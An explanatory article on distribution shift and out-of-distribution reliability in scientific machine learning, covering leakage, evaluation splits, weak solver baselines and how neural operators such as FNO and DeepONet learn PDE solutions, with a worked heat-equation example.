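# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the reliability of machine learning in science

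## What distribution shift is and why scientific models meet it

Scientific machine learning is the use of machine learning in science, mainly to predict how physical systems behave. In traditional computational science, modellers work deductively, starting from conservation laws, writing down equations and solving them numerically, whereas machine learning is inductive and starts from examples. Developers collect inputs with their correct outputs (the training data) and adjust a model's parameters until its outputs match. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that the relationships a model learns this way need not be causal. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases on which people later use the model. A relationship that held throughout the training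 data may fail after a shift, and developers may be unable to detect this beforehand from the training data.

Such models are sometimes used in place of a simulation. Many physical laws take the form of a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates the rates of change of a quantity in space and time. A simple example is the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x², where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and k sets how quickly heat spreads. A numerical solver computes u from the starting temperatures. Subedi and Tewari (2025) explain in *Operator Learning* that the solver begins from scratch for every new starting state, which is a burden in engineering design, where many solutions may be needed. A surrogate is a fast learned model that replaces the solver. Its developers run a batch of simulations once, train the model on them, and get later answers with less computation and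 a small loss of accuracy. Neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of a family of PDEs, are surrogates of this kind.

Scientists also use machine learning to forecast from records. AI models of the atmosphere mostly train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The standard one is ERA5. Another use is screening, in which chemists train a model on substances with measured properties and use it to rank a much larger set of unmeasured ones, so that they can test the most promising in the laboratory.

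In all three, scientists tend to be most interested in cases the data don't cover. A designer wants a shape that no one has simulated. A screening campaign searches for something better than every known substance, so its top candidates are apt to be unusual. Forecasters care a great deal about rare events, such as record-breaking weather. Other questions are about a future in which conditions will have changed. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Scientists can calibrate a model of it on recent surface velocities and check it against the last decade's movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, but they want to know how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. Each step from calibration to prediction involves more complex processes and has less data to support it.

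The shift is already visible in the climate record. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) split the ERA5 data for 1979–2025 into five periods and compared each later period with 1979–1988 on four variables, including air temperature and precipitation. The statistical evidence of a difference grew stronger with each successive period, on three measures of distance. Stronger evidence that the distributions differ doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference, though the plotted distributions do move. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that climate projection is inherently an out-of-distribution task.

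### One model, two expected errors

Write x for the input and y for the correct output. The training examples come from one joint distribution, P_train(x, y), and the cases met in use come from another, P_test(x, y). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for instance by its squared error. The expected error of a model f under a distribution P is its average loss over cases from P:

R_P(f) = E[ ℓ(y, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

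The same model therefore has two expected errors, one under P_train and one under P_test. The common practice of testing on a random held-out part of the data estimates only the first. That is enough if the two distributions are the same, in which case the model is working in-distribution. If they differ, the model is working out-of-distribution (OOD), and the held-out error may be far from the error users see.

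The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. More exactly, x belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of x, however small, has positive probability. If k is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 5, the support is the interval from 1 to 5. The value 7.5 is outside the support, but 2 is inside it even if no training example has exactly k = 2.

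A distribution can shift without changing its support, the set of values that can occur. For example, users may ask about values near 5 more often than those values appear in the training data. In that case, more data of the same kind would in principle settle every answer. A new dataset also does not always come from a new distribution. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), a study of ocean models, treats the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, as out-of-sample because the model was not trained on it, but still in-distribution. It treats warming scenarios as the harder, out-of-distribution case.

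### Changed inputs and changed relations

Any joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each output is for a given input, and either factor can change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift, a change in P(x), with the usual example of a vision system trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In concept shift, P(x) stays the same but P(y|x) changes, so the correct output for a given input is different.

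Because the laws of physics do not change between the training data and the application, science should meet only covariate shift, provided that x contains everything that matters to y. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues apply this reasoning when they use the seasons as a stand-in for climate change. Summer brings different inputs from winter, but mass, momentum and energy obey the same conservation laws. In field data, however, x often leaves out something that matters to y.

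*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Towers at 207 sites, mostly in North America and Europe, measure how much carbon and water ecosystems exchange with the air, and researchers want to predict these flows for places without a tower. The inputs are weather, vegetation type and satellite data. Soil and undergrowth also affect the flows, but nobody has full global data on them, so two sites with identical inputs can have different flows. The relation between the available inputs and the flows can therefore differ between sites even though the physics is the same.

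Fries and colleagues measured the two changes separately. For the inputs, they trained a classifier to tell training cases from test cases; the better it does, the larger the shift. For the relation, they reweighted the test cases so that their inputs matched the training inputs, and used the remaining rise in error as the measure of change. They applied both measures to three tests: later years at known sites, randomly chosen new sites, and the 40 hottest sites. The input shift grew in that order, but the change in the relation did not. For evapotranspiration (water passing from plants and soil to the air), the relation changed markedly for later years and hot sites, and less for random new sites. A small input shift can therefore accompany a marked change in the relation. The researchers acknowledge that their method can compare relations only where the training and test inputs overlap.

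A model can also learn a relation that is only a feature of the record. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily throughout the period of good observations, so a climate model can use its concentration as a clock. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes how one member of the ACE2 family of models failed to warm at the expected rate when researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. A physics-based model warms when the ocean it is given warms, even with carbon dioxide fixed at pre-industrial levels. Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs prevents this shortcut but does not teach the model the right relation. One ACE2 variant without this input missed the warming trend by 0.06 K per decade over its training years, 1979–2008, and by 0.28 K per decade over 2015–2024. The second figure is rough because ten years is a short span for a trend,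 but its direction agrees with other tests of these models.

### Why guarantees stop at the edge of the support

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define interpolation as inference about the input–output relation inside the support of the training distribution, and extrapolation as inference outside it. A rival, geometric definition counts a new point as interpolation if it falls in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this definition works badly when inputs have many dimensions. For points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land in the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion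 at d = 100. Image classifiers that perform very well are therefore extrapolating nearly all the time in the geometric sense, so the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will work. The support definition avoids this problem because a new case from the training distribution lies within the support whether or not it lies in the hull of a finite sample. In practice, however, nobody can read the support off a dataset with many variables.

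The support matters because typical guarantees in learning theory don't cover cases outside it. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* that the classical results assume training and evaluation cases come from the same distribution. Given enough examples, a typical guarantee bounds R_train(f). But R_train is an average weighted by P_train, which gives zero weight to any region outside the support. Changing the model's predictions or the true answers there would leave both R_train and the bound unchanged.

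*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states this formally. The training distribution determines P(y|x) except on sets of inputs that have zero probability under it. If the test distribution gives positive probability to inputs outside the training support, the average of the training relation over the test inputs is arbitrary, and an older error bound that relied on such an average becomes undefined. The paper instead matches each test input with nearby training inputs and compares the outputs across each pair, assuming that neither the model nor the loss changes too abruptly. This fixes the problem with the older bound, but estimating the new one requires labelled examples from the test distribution, and none exist for the climate of 2100.

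Extrapolation requires an added assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann sort these assumptions into three kinds: those about the form of the relation (for example, that it is linear), those about some property that continues to hold beyond the data (for example, that the relation keeps rising or repeats), and those about the mechanism. Someone who measures gravity in a laboratory can work out the energy needed to launch a rocket, because the mechanism is known. A drug trial in adults gives much weaker grounds for a conclusion about infants.

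### A worked example: the cooling rod

Take a rod of length 1 with both ends held at temperature zero and a starting temperature of sin(πx). The heat equation then has the exact solution

u(x, t) = exp(−kπ²t) sin(πx).

The hottest point is always the middle, where sin(πx) = 1. At t = 0.05 its temperature is about 0.610 for k = 1, 0.228 for k = 3 and 0.085 for k = 5. These three values are the training data, and the model is the quadratic curve that passes through them.

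At k = 2 the quadratic gives 0.389 and the true value is 0.373, an error of about 4%. Its error never exceeds 0.018 between k = 1 and k = 5. At k = 7.5, however, it gives 0.244, about ten times the true value of 0.025. The curve also turns upward just past k = 5.2, which implies the physically absurd result that a rod that conducts heat faster stays hotter.

The trouble is not a bad fit, as other rules that match the three training values just as exactly show:

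| Rule used beyond k = 5 | Prediction at k = 7.5 (truth 0.025) |
|---|---|
| Continue the quadratic | 0.244 |
| Hold the last value | 0.085 |
| Continue the straight line through the last two points | −0.094 |
| Continue a straight line through the logarithms | 0.025 |

The last rule is right everywhere because the logarithm of the peak is proportional to k. The equation is the reason to prefer it, since the three numbers alone are not enough to identify it with certainty. Models built from decision trees commonly hold the last value outside their training data.

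More cautious assumptions can fail too. Pfister and Bühlmann propose bounds that assume the relation's slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes found inside it. In the rod example, even with the curve known perfectly from 1 to 5, the simplest version of these bounds puts the peak at k = 7.5 no higher than −0.020. The true value is higher because the curve keeps flattening beyond 5.

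The range of k here follows an experiment in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024), which trained neural operators on 400 solutions of the heat equation with k between 1 and 5 and tested them on k from 5 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 to 8.

### Average accuracy and reliability

Suppose 99 of every 100 users of the quadratic ask about a k between 1 and 5, and one asks about 7.5. The average error is then at most 0.02, which looks excellent, but the user who asks about 7.5 gets an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten, with no warning.

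The same masking occurs in real comparisons. In the tower data, Fries and colleagues found that the leading methods had similar median errors. At the hottest sites, two methods had fairly close medians, but the 90th-percentile weekly error across sites was nearly twice as large for a method designed to protect the worst-off groups as for an ordinary neural network.

The clearest case comes from climate. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight AI models trained on ERA5 and driven by observed sea temperatures. Most had smaller average errors against the historical record than a conventional climate model, though that model had not been tuned to the record. When the sea surface was made 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere, the AI models diverged widely. Two stayed fairly close to the conventional model, in which land warms more than the ocean, while three had the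 land cooling, which is implausible. No observations exist for such a climate, so the AI models can only be judged against physical models, and Henn and colleagues caution that failure here may have little bearing on a model's use in a climate close to today's. Still, the same three models had also understated the warming of 2015–2024, so the trend in the historical record did contain a clue to the problem. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) accordingly treats success on the historical record as a necessary but insufficient test of a climate model.

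Jakeman and colleagues list reliability across conditions as a criterion of trust separate from basic competence. A reliable model in this sense performs dependably over stated conditions and produces a warning when a case falls outside them. It does not have to work everywhere. The quadratic would be a reliable model of the rod if it had a stated range of 1 to 5 and an error limit of 0.018, and gave no prediction at 7.5. The range is easy to state and check when there is a single input. A model of an atmosphere or a molecule has thousands of inputs, which makes it hard to determine where the familiar region ends.

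## Stating the conditions of use and designing the test

Testing whether a model is reliable requires knowing where it is supposed to work, so developers should write down the conditions of use before they design the test. Jakeman and colleagues recommend separate descriptions of the conditions under which developers check the code, calibrate the model, validate it and apply it. Each description covers the boundary conditions, the external forcing, the geometry and the timescale. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar statement a workflow contract. The contract lists the changes that the model must tolerate in use, the properties that its predictions must keep (such as conservation of mass), and practical requirements such as speed and warnings.

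### The axes of shift

According to Dai and colleagues, shift typically occurs in the parameters of the equation, the geometry and boundary conditions, the resolution of the grid, the length of the forecast, and the way instruments turn the physical state into data. The instruments are easy to forget. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) cite models that predicted pneumonia from one hospital's images but failed to generalise to another's because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

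For a surrogate of the cooling rod, a statement of use might look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Axis | Range claimed | Region to hold out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | k from 1 to 5 | k above 4 |
| Geometry | Rods of length 0.8 to 1.2 | Rods longer than 1.1 |
| Boundary conditions | Ends held at a temperature between 0 and 0.2 | End temperatures above 0.15 |
| Resolution | 64 to 256 grid points | All 256-point cases |
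| Length of forecast | Up to 20 time steps | Steps 11 to 20 |
| Measuring instrument | Two makes of thermometer | All readings from one make |

A model that is reliable when one condition varies across its stated range may fail when several conditions vary together. Testing three values of each of six conditions already requires 729 combinations, too many for most test budgets, so the statement of conditions should make clear whether users may go to the edge of several ranges at once.

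### Holding out regions instead of random cases

Suppose a developer has simulated the rod at k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developer tests at k = 2 and fits the quadratic curve to k = 1, 3 and 5, the error is about 4%, as before. If the developer instead holds out the whole upper region and fits the curve to k = 1, 2 and 3, the prediction at k = 5 is 0.215, but the true value is 0.085. The same five simulations can therefore make the curve look reliable or show that it fails, depending on which ones the developer holds out.

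The second test measures how the method behaves beyond its data. The developer will probably refit the final model to all five values, and that model will do well at k = 5. But the failed test is still a reason not to trust it at k = 6 or 7. No split of the existing data can directly test conditions outside their range, and a good result at one distance from the training data is weak evidence about a greater distance.

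Four kinds of split are common, and they support different claims:

| Split | What the developer holds out | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual cases | Accuracy on more cases from the same sources and period | Near-copies of a test case may be in the training data |
| Grouped | Whole patients, sites or simulations | Accuracy on new members of the same population | The groups may share data or resemble each other closely |
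| Time-ordered | Everything after a date | Accuracy in the period that follows | A few years may contain little of the change to come |
| Extreme-value | The top or bottom of a range | Extrapolation in that direction, about that far | Few cases, and no evidence about other directions |

The flux-tower study described above used the last three, with later years, new sites and the hottest sites.

Random and grouped splits can give very different estimates of accuracy. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) cut recordings of brain activity into segments a few seconds long and trained several kinds of classifier to tell patients from healthy people. On a dataset of 28 people, half of them patients, an ensemble of decision trees was 97% accurate when the researchers split the segments at random, but 65% accurate when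 they kept all of each person's segments on the same side of the split. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. With the random split, the model could recognise the person instead of the disease. Grouping the segments by person also lowered the accuracy of a recent foundation model, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of recordings, by an average of 23 percentage points over three datasets.

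In work on PDEs, the natural group is the simulation, because two snapshots taken a few time steps apart in one run are almost the same case. Grouping isn't a complete safeguard, however. *bioLeak* (2026) cautions that holding out a whole study does not guarantee independence, because its software for finding such problems detected many near-duplicate samples across supposedly separate studies in public data.

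A random split can be valid. Kapoor and Narayanan allow dependence between training and test cases if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, a model that will only ever monitor the patients it was trained on can fairly be tested on new recordings from those patients.

### Leakage

Leakage usually means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan define it more broadly as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types in three groups. In the first group, researchers do not separate training and test data cleanly. They may have no test set, use both sets when processing the data or selecting input variables, or leave duplicates on both sides of the split. In the second, the model uses illegitimate inputs, such as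 whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. In the third, the test set does not come from the distribution that the claim is about. This group includes training on data from after the test period, having related cases on both sides of the split, and biased sampling of the test cases.

Their survey collected 22 papers that had found errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 published studies. Leakage occurred in every field. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, Jerdee (2025) used language models to filter five million papers down to about a thousand, and doubled the number of papers known to be affected.

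These totals show that leakage is widespread, but they can't show what share of all studies it affects, because the studies weren't a random sample. Estimates within single fields vary a lot. Racz and Csukly examined 119 evaluations in 95 articles on schizophrenia and found leakage in 74, none in 25, and too little detail to judge in the other 20. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rates 85 of 91 studies at low risk, but it relied on what the studies reported about their data handling, which may not reveal errors. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran four prominent studies of civil war prediction, they found errors in all four that no reader could have caught from the papers alone. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

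Some kinds of leakage change test scores far more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced them one at a time into tests on 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Rescaling the inputs with statistics from the full dataset, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Time-related leakage added an average of 0.023 on the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and ordinary random cross-validation could not detect it. These results all come from yes-or-no classification of tabular data with a median of about 1,900 rows, and the effect of picking seeds disappeared by 5,000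 rows. The effects may be quite different in size for fields that vary in space and time.

The result about choosing models matters for tests under shift, where the temptation to choose a model by its test results is strong. A developer who tries ten training methods and keeps the one that does best on the hottest sites has, in effect, used those sites for training, and needs another set of hot sites to get an unbiased estimate of the model's performance. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tell researchers to fix all the splits, including the out-of-distribution one, before tuning begins.

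### The degradation factor and its traps

Researchers often summarise the outcome of a test under shift by the degradation factor,

D = E_shift / E_base,

where E_base is the model's error in-distribution and E_shift its error under the shift. In Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, E_shift is the worst error over a fixed set of shifted conditions. A factor of 1 means that the shift did no harm.

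The factor is useful for finding out which shifts hurt a given model, but it is a poor way to choose between models, because a high error before the shift can make the factor small. For example, suppose one model's error rises from 1% to 4% and another's rises from 5% to 6%. The first has a factor of 4 and the second a factor of 1.2, yet the first is more accurate both before and after the shift.

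Shikhman's results include an example of this ambiguity. On the Poisson equation, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) was the most accurate of three architectures in-distribution, but its factor was 18.4 when the grid resolution changed. A convolutional neural operator, the least accurate in-distribution, had a factor of 1.05. These two factors alone do not determine which model to use on the new grid. The FNO would still be more accurate if the convolutional operator's in-distribution error was more than about 17.5 times the FNO's. Shikhman also reports the absolute in-distribution errors, partly for this reason.

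The factor also depends on how far the test extends. For the rod's quadratic curve, dividing the largest error beyond k = 5 by the largest error between 1 and 5 gives a factor of about 3 if the test stops at k = 6, 13 if it stops at 7.5 and 45 if it stops at 10. Factors from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same shifted conditions.

A report of a test under shift should give the absolute error with and without the shift, in units that a user of the model understands. It should also give the worst case or a high percentile, since the average can hide the failures that matter most. Finally, it should give the spread over training seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting values. This spread can be very large. Shikhman trained each architecture 50 times on each equation. For the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of financial options, the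 convolutional operator's factor under new types of payoff averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 7.8. The 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 14.4 describes the mean over many trainings, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how much the result of a single training may vary. Huang and colleagues ask for at least three seeds, which can reveal a gross instability but are hardly enough to measure its size.

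### A fair race against a conventional solver

Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate, so the test should include a conventional solver. Any solver can run faster on a coarser grid, but with a larger error. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, give two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the surrogate and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, even a solver run on a coarse grid could appear many times faster than the same solver run on a fine one. The second is to use a solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

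The original FNO paper compared a network that took 0.005 seconds with a considerably more accurate solver that took 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440. It advertised a speedup of up to a thousand. When McGreivy and Hakim used another type of solver on a grid coarse enough to match the network's accuracy, the speedup fell to about 7. Their solver ran on a laptop's CPU and the network on a GPU, so even that figure depends on the hardware.

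When the conditions shift, the accuracies of the surrogate and the solver need to be matched again. A solver has no training range, but its error also changes with the conditions. A fluid with lower viscosity, for example, may need a finer grid. If a surrogate's error rises from 1% to 4% outside its training range, the fair comparison is with a solver that has a 4% error under the new conditions, which may be a good deal faster than the solver used in the original comparison.

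The surrogate also has to repay the cost of its training. It breaks even after

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_solver − t_model)

queries, where the numerator is the time spent on generating data and training, and the denominator is the time saved per query. Huang and colleagues apply this to the FNO paper's own showcase, which needed 30,000 solutions. Data and training took about 12 hours, so N is 43,200 / 2.195, or about 20,000. The whole job took about 12 hours with the network and 18 with the solver, which makes the 440-fold speed-up a gain of 1.5 from start to finish. If the solver were only 7 times slower than the network and the 12 hours stayed the same, break-even would come at about 1.4 million queries.

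Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point for Darcy flow (slow flow through a porous material) at matched accuracy, with 1,000 training solutions. The break-even point rose from about 30,000 queries on a 64 × 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network's error depended on its training data, not the grid, so a solver could still match its accuracy on a coarse grid, while the network needed more computation on finer grids. The comparison favours surrogates much more when the training data already exist or serve many projects.

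### The 2024 review of weak baselines, and what followed

McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the solver. By their two rules, 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair, and the fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. They also reran ten of the studies, mostly highly cited ones, against stronger solvers. The solver outperformed machine learning in seven, and in the other three, including the FNO case, machine learning had a smaller advantage than originally claimed.

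McGreivy and Hakim graded the articles by their own judgement, giving them the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and asked the original authors to point out mistakes. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 articles. In seven the authors agreed and suggested improvements, in two they added information and in six they disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of the 76 grades and one of the ten reruns as a result. The team behind one prominent learned solver had claimed a 40- to 80-fold speed-up. They later ran a stronger conventional solver and found it faster than a learned solver similar to their own.

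The 79% figure covers the literature up to early 2023 and excludes weather, climate, Darcy flow and physics-informed neural networks, which train on the equation itself. It should not be used as an estimate for today's papers or for other fields. For this reason, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), on the design of material layouts, declines to compare its own share of weak baselines with it. The procedure that paper contributes is to start from the published speed ratio, rerun the released conventional code on one's own machine, improve the implementation, match the quality of the results, and record how the ratio changes at every step. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) calls for comparisons at fixed physical accuracy, judged by the quantities that matter in the application, with hardware and numerical tolerance reported.

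The standards have become more explicit since 2024, but the shared benchmarks do not yet meet them. In October 2026 Huang and colleagues found no suite that combined strong conventional solvers, reduced-order models (a kind of conventional surrogate that needs less computation) and tests under shift. Which model performs better can also depend on the suite. The FNO beats the U-Net, a widely used image-processing network, on all eleven tasks of one benchmark, on 43% of the tasks of a second and on 20% of a third.

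## How neural operators learn to solve physical equations

A numerical solver works on one instance of an equation at a time, such as the cooling rod with one starting temperature profile and one value of k. Physics-informed neural networks usually have the same limit. Dai and colleagues describe them as learning the solution of a single instance, so a new instance generally requires new training.

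A neural operator covers a whole family of instances. A function a, such as the starting temperature profile, specifies each instance, and the function u is its solution. The network is trained to approximate the solution operator G, which is the rule u = G(a). Mathematicians call G an operator because its input and output are both functions. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* that approximating G is typically much harder than finding one solution.

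The operator can be nonlinear even when the equation is linear. Darcy flow, for example, obeys −∇·(a∇u) = f, where a is the permeability of the material, u the pressure and f a source of fluid. Doubling f doubles the pressure, but doubling a halves it, so the operator that maps a to u is nonlinear.

### From simulations to a trained model

Developers first choose a distribution of inputs, draw examples from it and solve each one with a conventional numerical method. For Darcy flow, Li and colleagues drew random materials whose permeability was either 12 or 3 at each point, solved the equation on a 421 × 421 grid and kept only some of the grid points to get coarser versions. They trained on 1,000 solutions and tested on 200 more.

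The method for generating random inputs determines the training distribution, and it usually produces smooth functions. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid, Li and colleagues generated starting states by adding waves together. The typical amplitude of a wave with n cycles across the domain was proportional to 1/(4π²n² + 25), so a wave with ten cycles typically had about 1/62 the amplitude of a wave with one.

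Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, commonly the relative L2 error,

E = ‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖, where ‖u‖² = ∫ u(x)² dx,

and û is the prediction. On a grid, a sum over the grid points replaces the integral. Suppose the predicted profile of the rod has the right shape but a peak 0.01 too high. The relative error is 1.6% if the true peak is 0.610 and 12% if it is 0.085. Without the division, instances with large solutions would dominate the training. Subedi and Tewari add that researchers often prefer the relative loss because it has given better results in practice.

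To use the trained network, a scientist supplies a new input function on a grid, and the network outputs the solution. If the system changes over time, the network can either predict the whole period at once or predict one step and take its own output as the next input. Stepping allows forecasts of any length, but the errors in each prediction become part of the next input.

### Inside the Fourier neural operator

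The FNO relies on the fact that a function on a regular domain can be written as a sum of waves, called modes, each with its own amplitude and phase. The network works as follows:

1. **Lift.** A small network turns the input value at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels. Li and colleagues used 64 channels for one-dimensional problems and 32 for two-dimensional ones.
2. **Transform.** The fast Fourier transform converts each channel from values at points to amplitudes and phases of modes.
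3. **Truncate.** The layer keeps only the lowest modes, for instance the lowest 12 in each direction, and drops the rest.
4. **Multiply.** At each remaining mode, a learned matrix of complex numbers rescales and mixes the channels.
5. **Transform back.** The inverse transform returns the channels to values at points.
6. **Add a local term.** A second learned matrix acts on the original channels at each point separately, and the layer adds the result.
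7. **Apply a nonlinearity.** A fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on every value.

Everything after the lift makes up one Fourier layer:

v_{l+1}(x) = σ( W_l v_l(x) + F⁻¹[ R_l(k) · (F v_l)(k) ](x) ).

Here v_l(x) is the list of channels at point x in layer l, F is the Fourier transform, R_l(k) is the learned matrix for mode k (zero for the dropped modes), W_l is the local matrix and σ is the nonlinearity. Li and colleagues stacked four of these layers, followed by another small network that converts the channels at each point into the solution.

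Multiplying modes is equivalent to a convolution over the whole domain, so one layer lets every point influence every other. An ordinary convolutional network needs many layers to do this because each filter covers only a few neighbouring points. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) also notes that the computation grows as n log n for n grid points instead of n². However, the fast transform needs a uniform grid.

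The output can contain high modes even though the Fourier step drops them, because the local term passes through those in its input and the nonlinearity creates new ones. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency, since sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2. Li and colleagues cite a fluid-flow solution that has an error of about 2% when cut to 20 modes, while an FNO with 12 modes per layer had an error of 1% or less.

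### DeepONet, and when each design suits

The other founding design is a year older. Lu, Jin and Karniadakis (2019), in *DeepONet*, built a network on a theorem about operators that Chen and Chen had proved in 1995. It writes the solution at a point y as

û(y) = Σ_j b_j(a(x₁), …, a(x_m)) · t_j(y), with j running from 1 to p.

One network, the branch, takes the input function's values at m fixed sensor positions and produces the coefficients b_j. Another network, the trunk, takes the position y and produces the basis functions t_j. Sine waves would be a natural basis for the rod, but a DeepONet learns its basis from the data. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the same p basis functions. This works well for smooth fields, but a sharp front that can lie anywhere may need a great many basis functions.

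The FNO suits data on uniform grids. DeepONet suits irregular shapes and scattered output points because its trunk accepts any position, though in its basic form the input sensors must stay at the positions used in training. Which design is more accurate depends on the problem. *Operator Learning for Consolidation* (2025), on the slow settling of wet soil under load, found the two comparable, and its DeepONet trained faster. On Darcy flow, *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports an error of 0.47% for an FNO and 5.42% for a DeepONet with nearly three times as many parameters. Neither comparison shows which design will be more accurate on a new problem, so it makes sense to start from the geometry of the data and test both if both are feasible.

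### Architectures in use in 2025 and 2026

Both designs are still widely used, though now often as baselines. Newer models such as *Higher-Order Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) build on the Fourier design, and *AOT-POT* (2026) lists several variants that extend the FNO to irregular geometries.

Many of the leading models for complicated shapes are now transformers. A transformer updates each element of its input with a weighted average of all the others, which takes too much computation for a mesh with hundreds of thousands of points. Recent models such as Transolver and LinearNO therefore pool the points into a much smaller set of latent tokens, let the tokens interact, and spread the results back over the points. *PANO* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) pools the points in several ways in parallel, so that detail lost in one pooling may survive in another. In one test with about 330,000 points around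 an aircraft, direct interaction would involve about 10¹¹ pairs of points, while the model's 2,048 tokens form at most about 4 million pairs.

On Darcy flow at three resolutions, the larger PANO model had errors of 0.39% to 0.50%, compared with 0.50% to 0.53% for LinearNO. The original FNO paper reported an error of about 1%, but the FNO mentioned above had an error of 0.47%. Because the amount of data and the training set-up can matter this much, errors from different papers are a poor basis for ranking architectures.

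Foundation models are another recent approach. Developers pretrain one large network on simulations of many equations, and users usually fine-tune it on a few solutions of their own. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) compared four fine-tuned foundation models (DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus) with an FNO and a DeepONet trained from scratch. On short forecasts, at least one foundation model beat both in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and training budget.

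### A solution operator in sine modes

The heat equation gives a solution operator simple enough to write down in full. Any reasonable starting profile of the rod is a sum of sine modes, c₁ sin(πx) + c₂ sin(2πx) + c₃ sin(3πx) and so on. As the rod cools, each mode keeps its shape and shrinks by its own factor,

λ_j = exp(−kπ²j²t).

The operator is therefore a list of multipliers, one for each mode. Take k = 1 and t = 0.05, and consider a model that has one adjustable multiplier θ_j per mode. Suppose that every training input contains only modes 1, 2 and 3. The squared error on an example is then proportional to

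c₁²(θ₁ − λ₁)² + c₂²(θ₂ − λ₂)² + c₃²(θ₃ − λ₃)².

A single example containing all three modes is enough to find their multipliers exactly. But θ₁₀ does not appear in the loss, so training leaves it at its initial value.

| Mode | True multiplier | Present in training inputs | Multiplier in a model with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | Yes | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.139 | Yes | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.012 | Yes | 0.012 |
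| 10 | About 4 × 10⁻²² | No | 0.5, or any other number |

When the model with θ₁₀ = 0.5 receives the rougher input sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(10πx), it keeps half of the ripple, which should vanish almost completely. The relative error is 0.1/0.610, or about 16%, although the error is zero on the training data and on any held-out data of the same kind. More examples with only the first three modes would not reduce this error.

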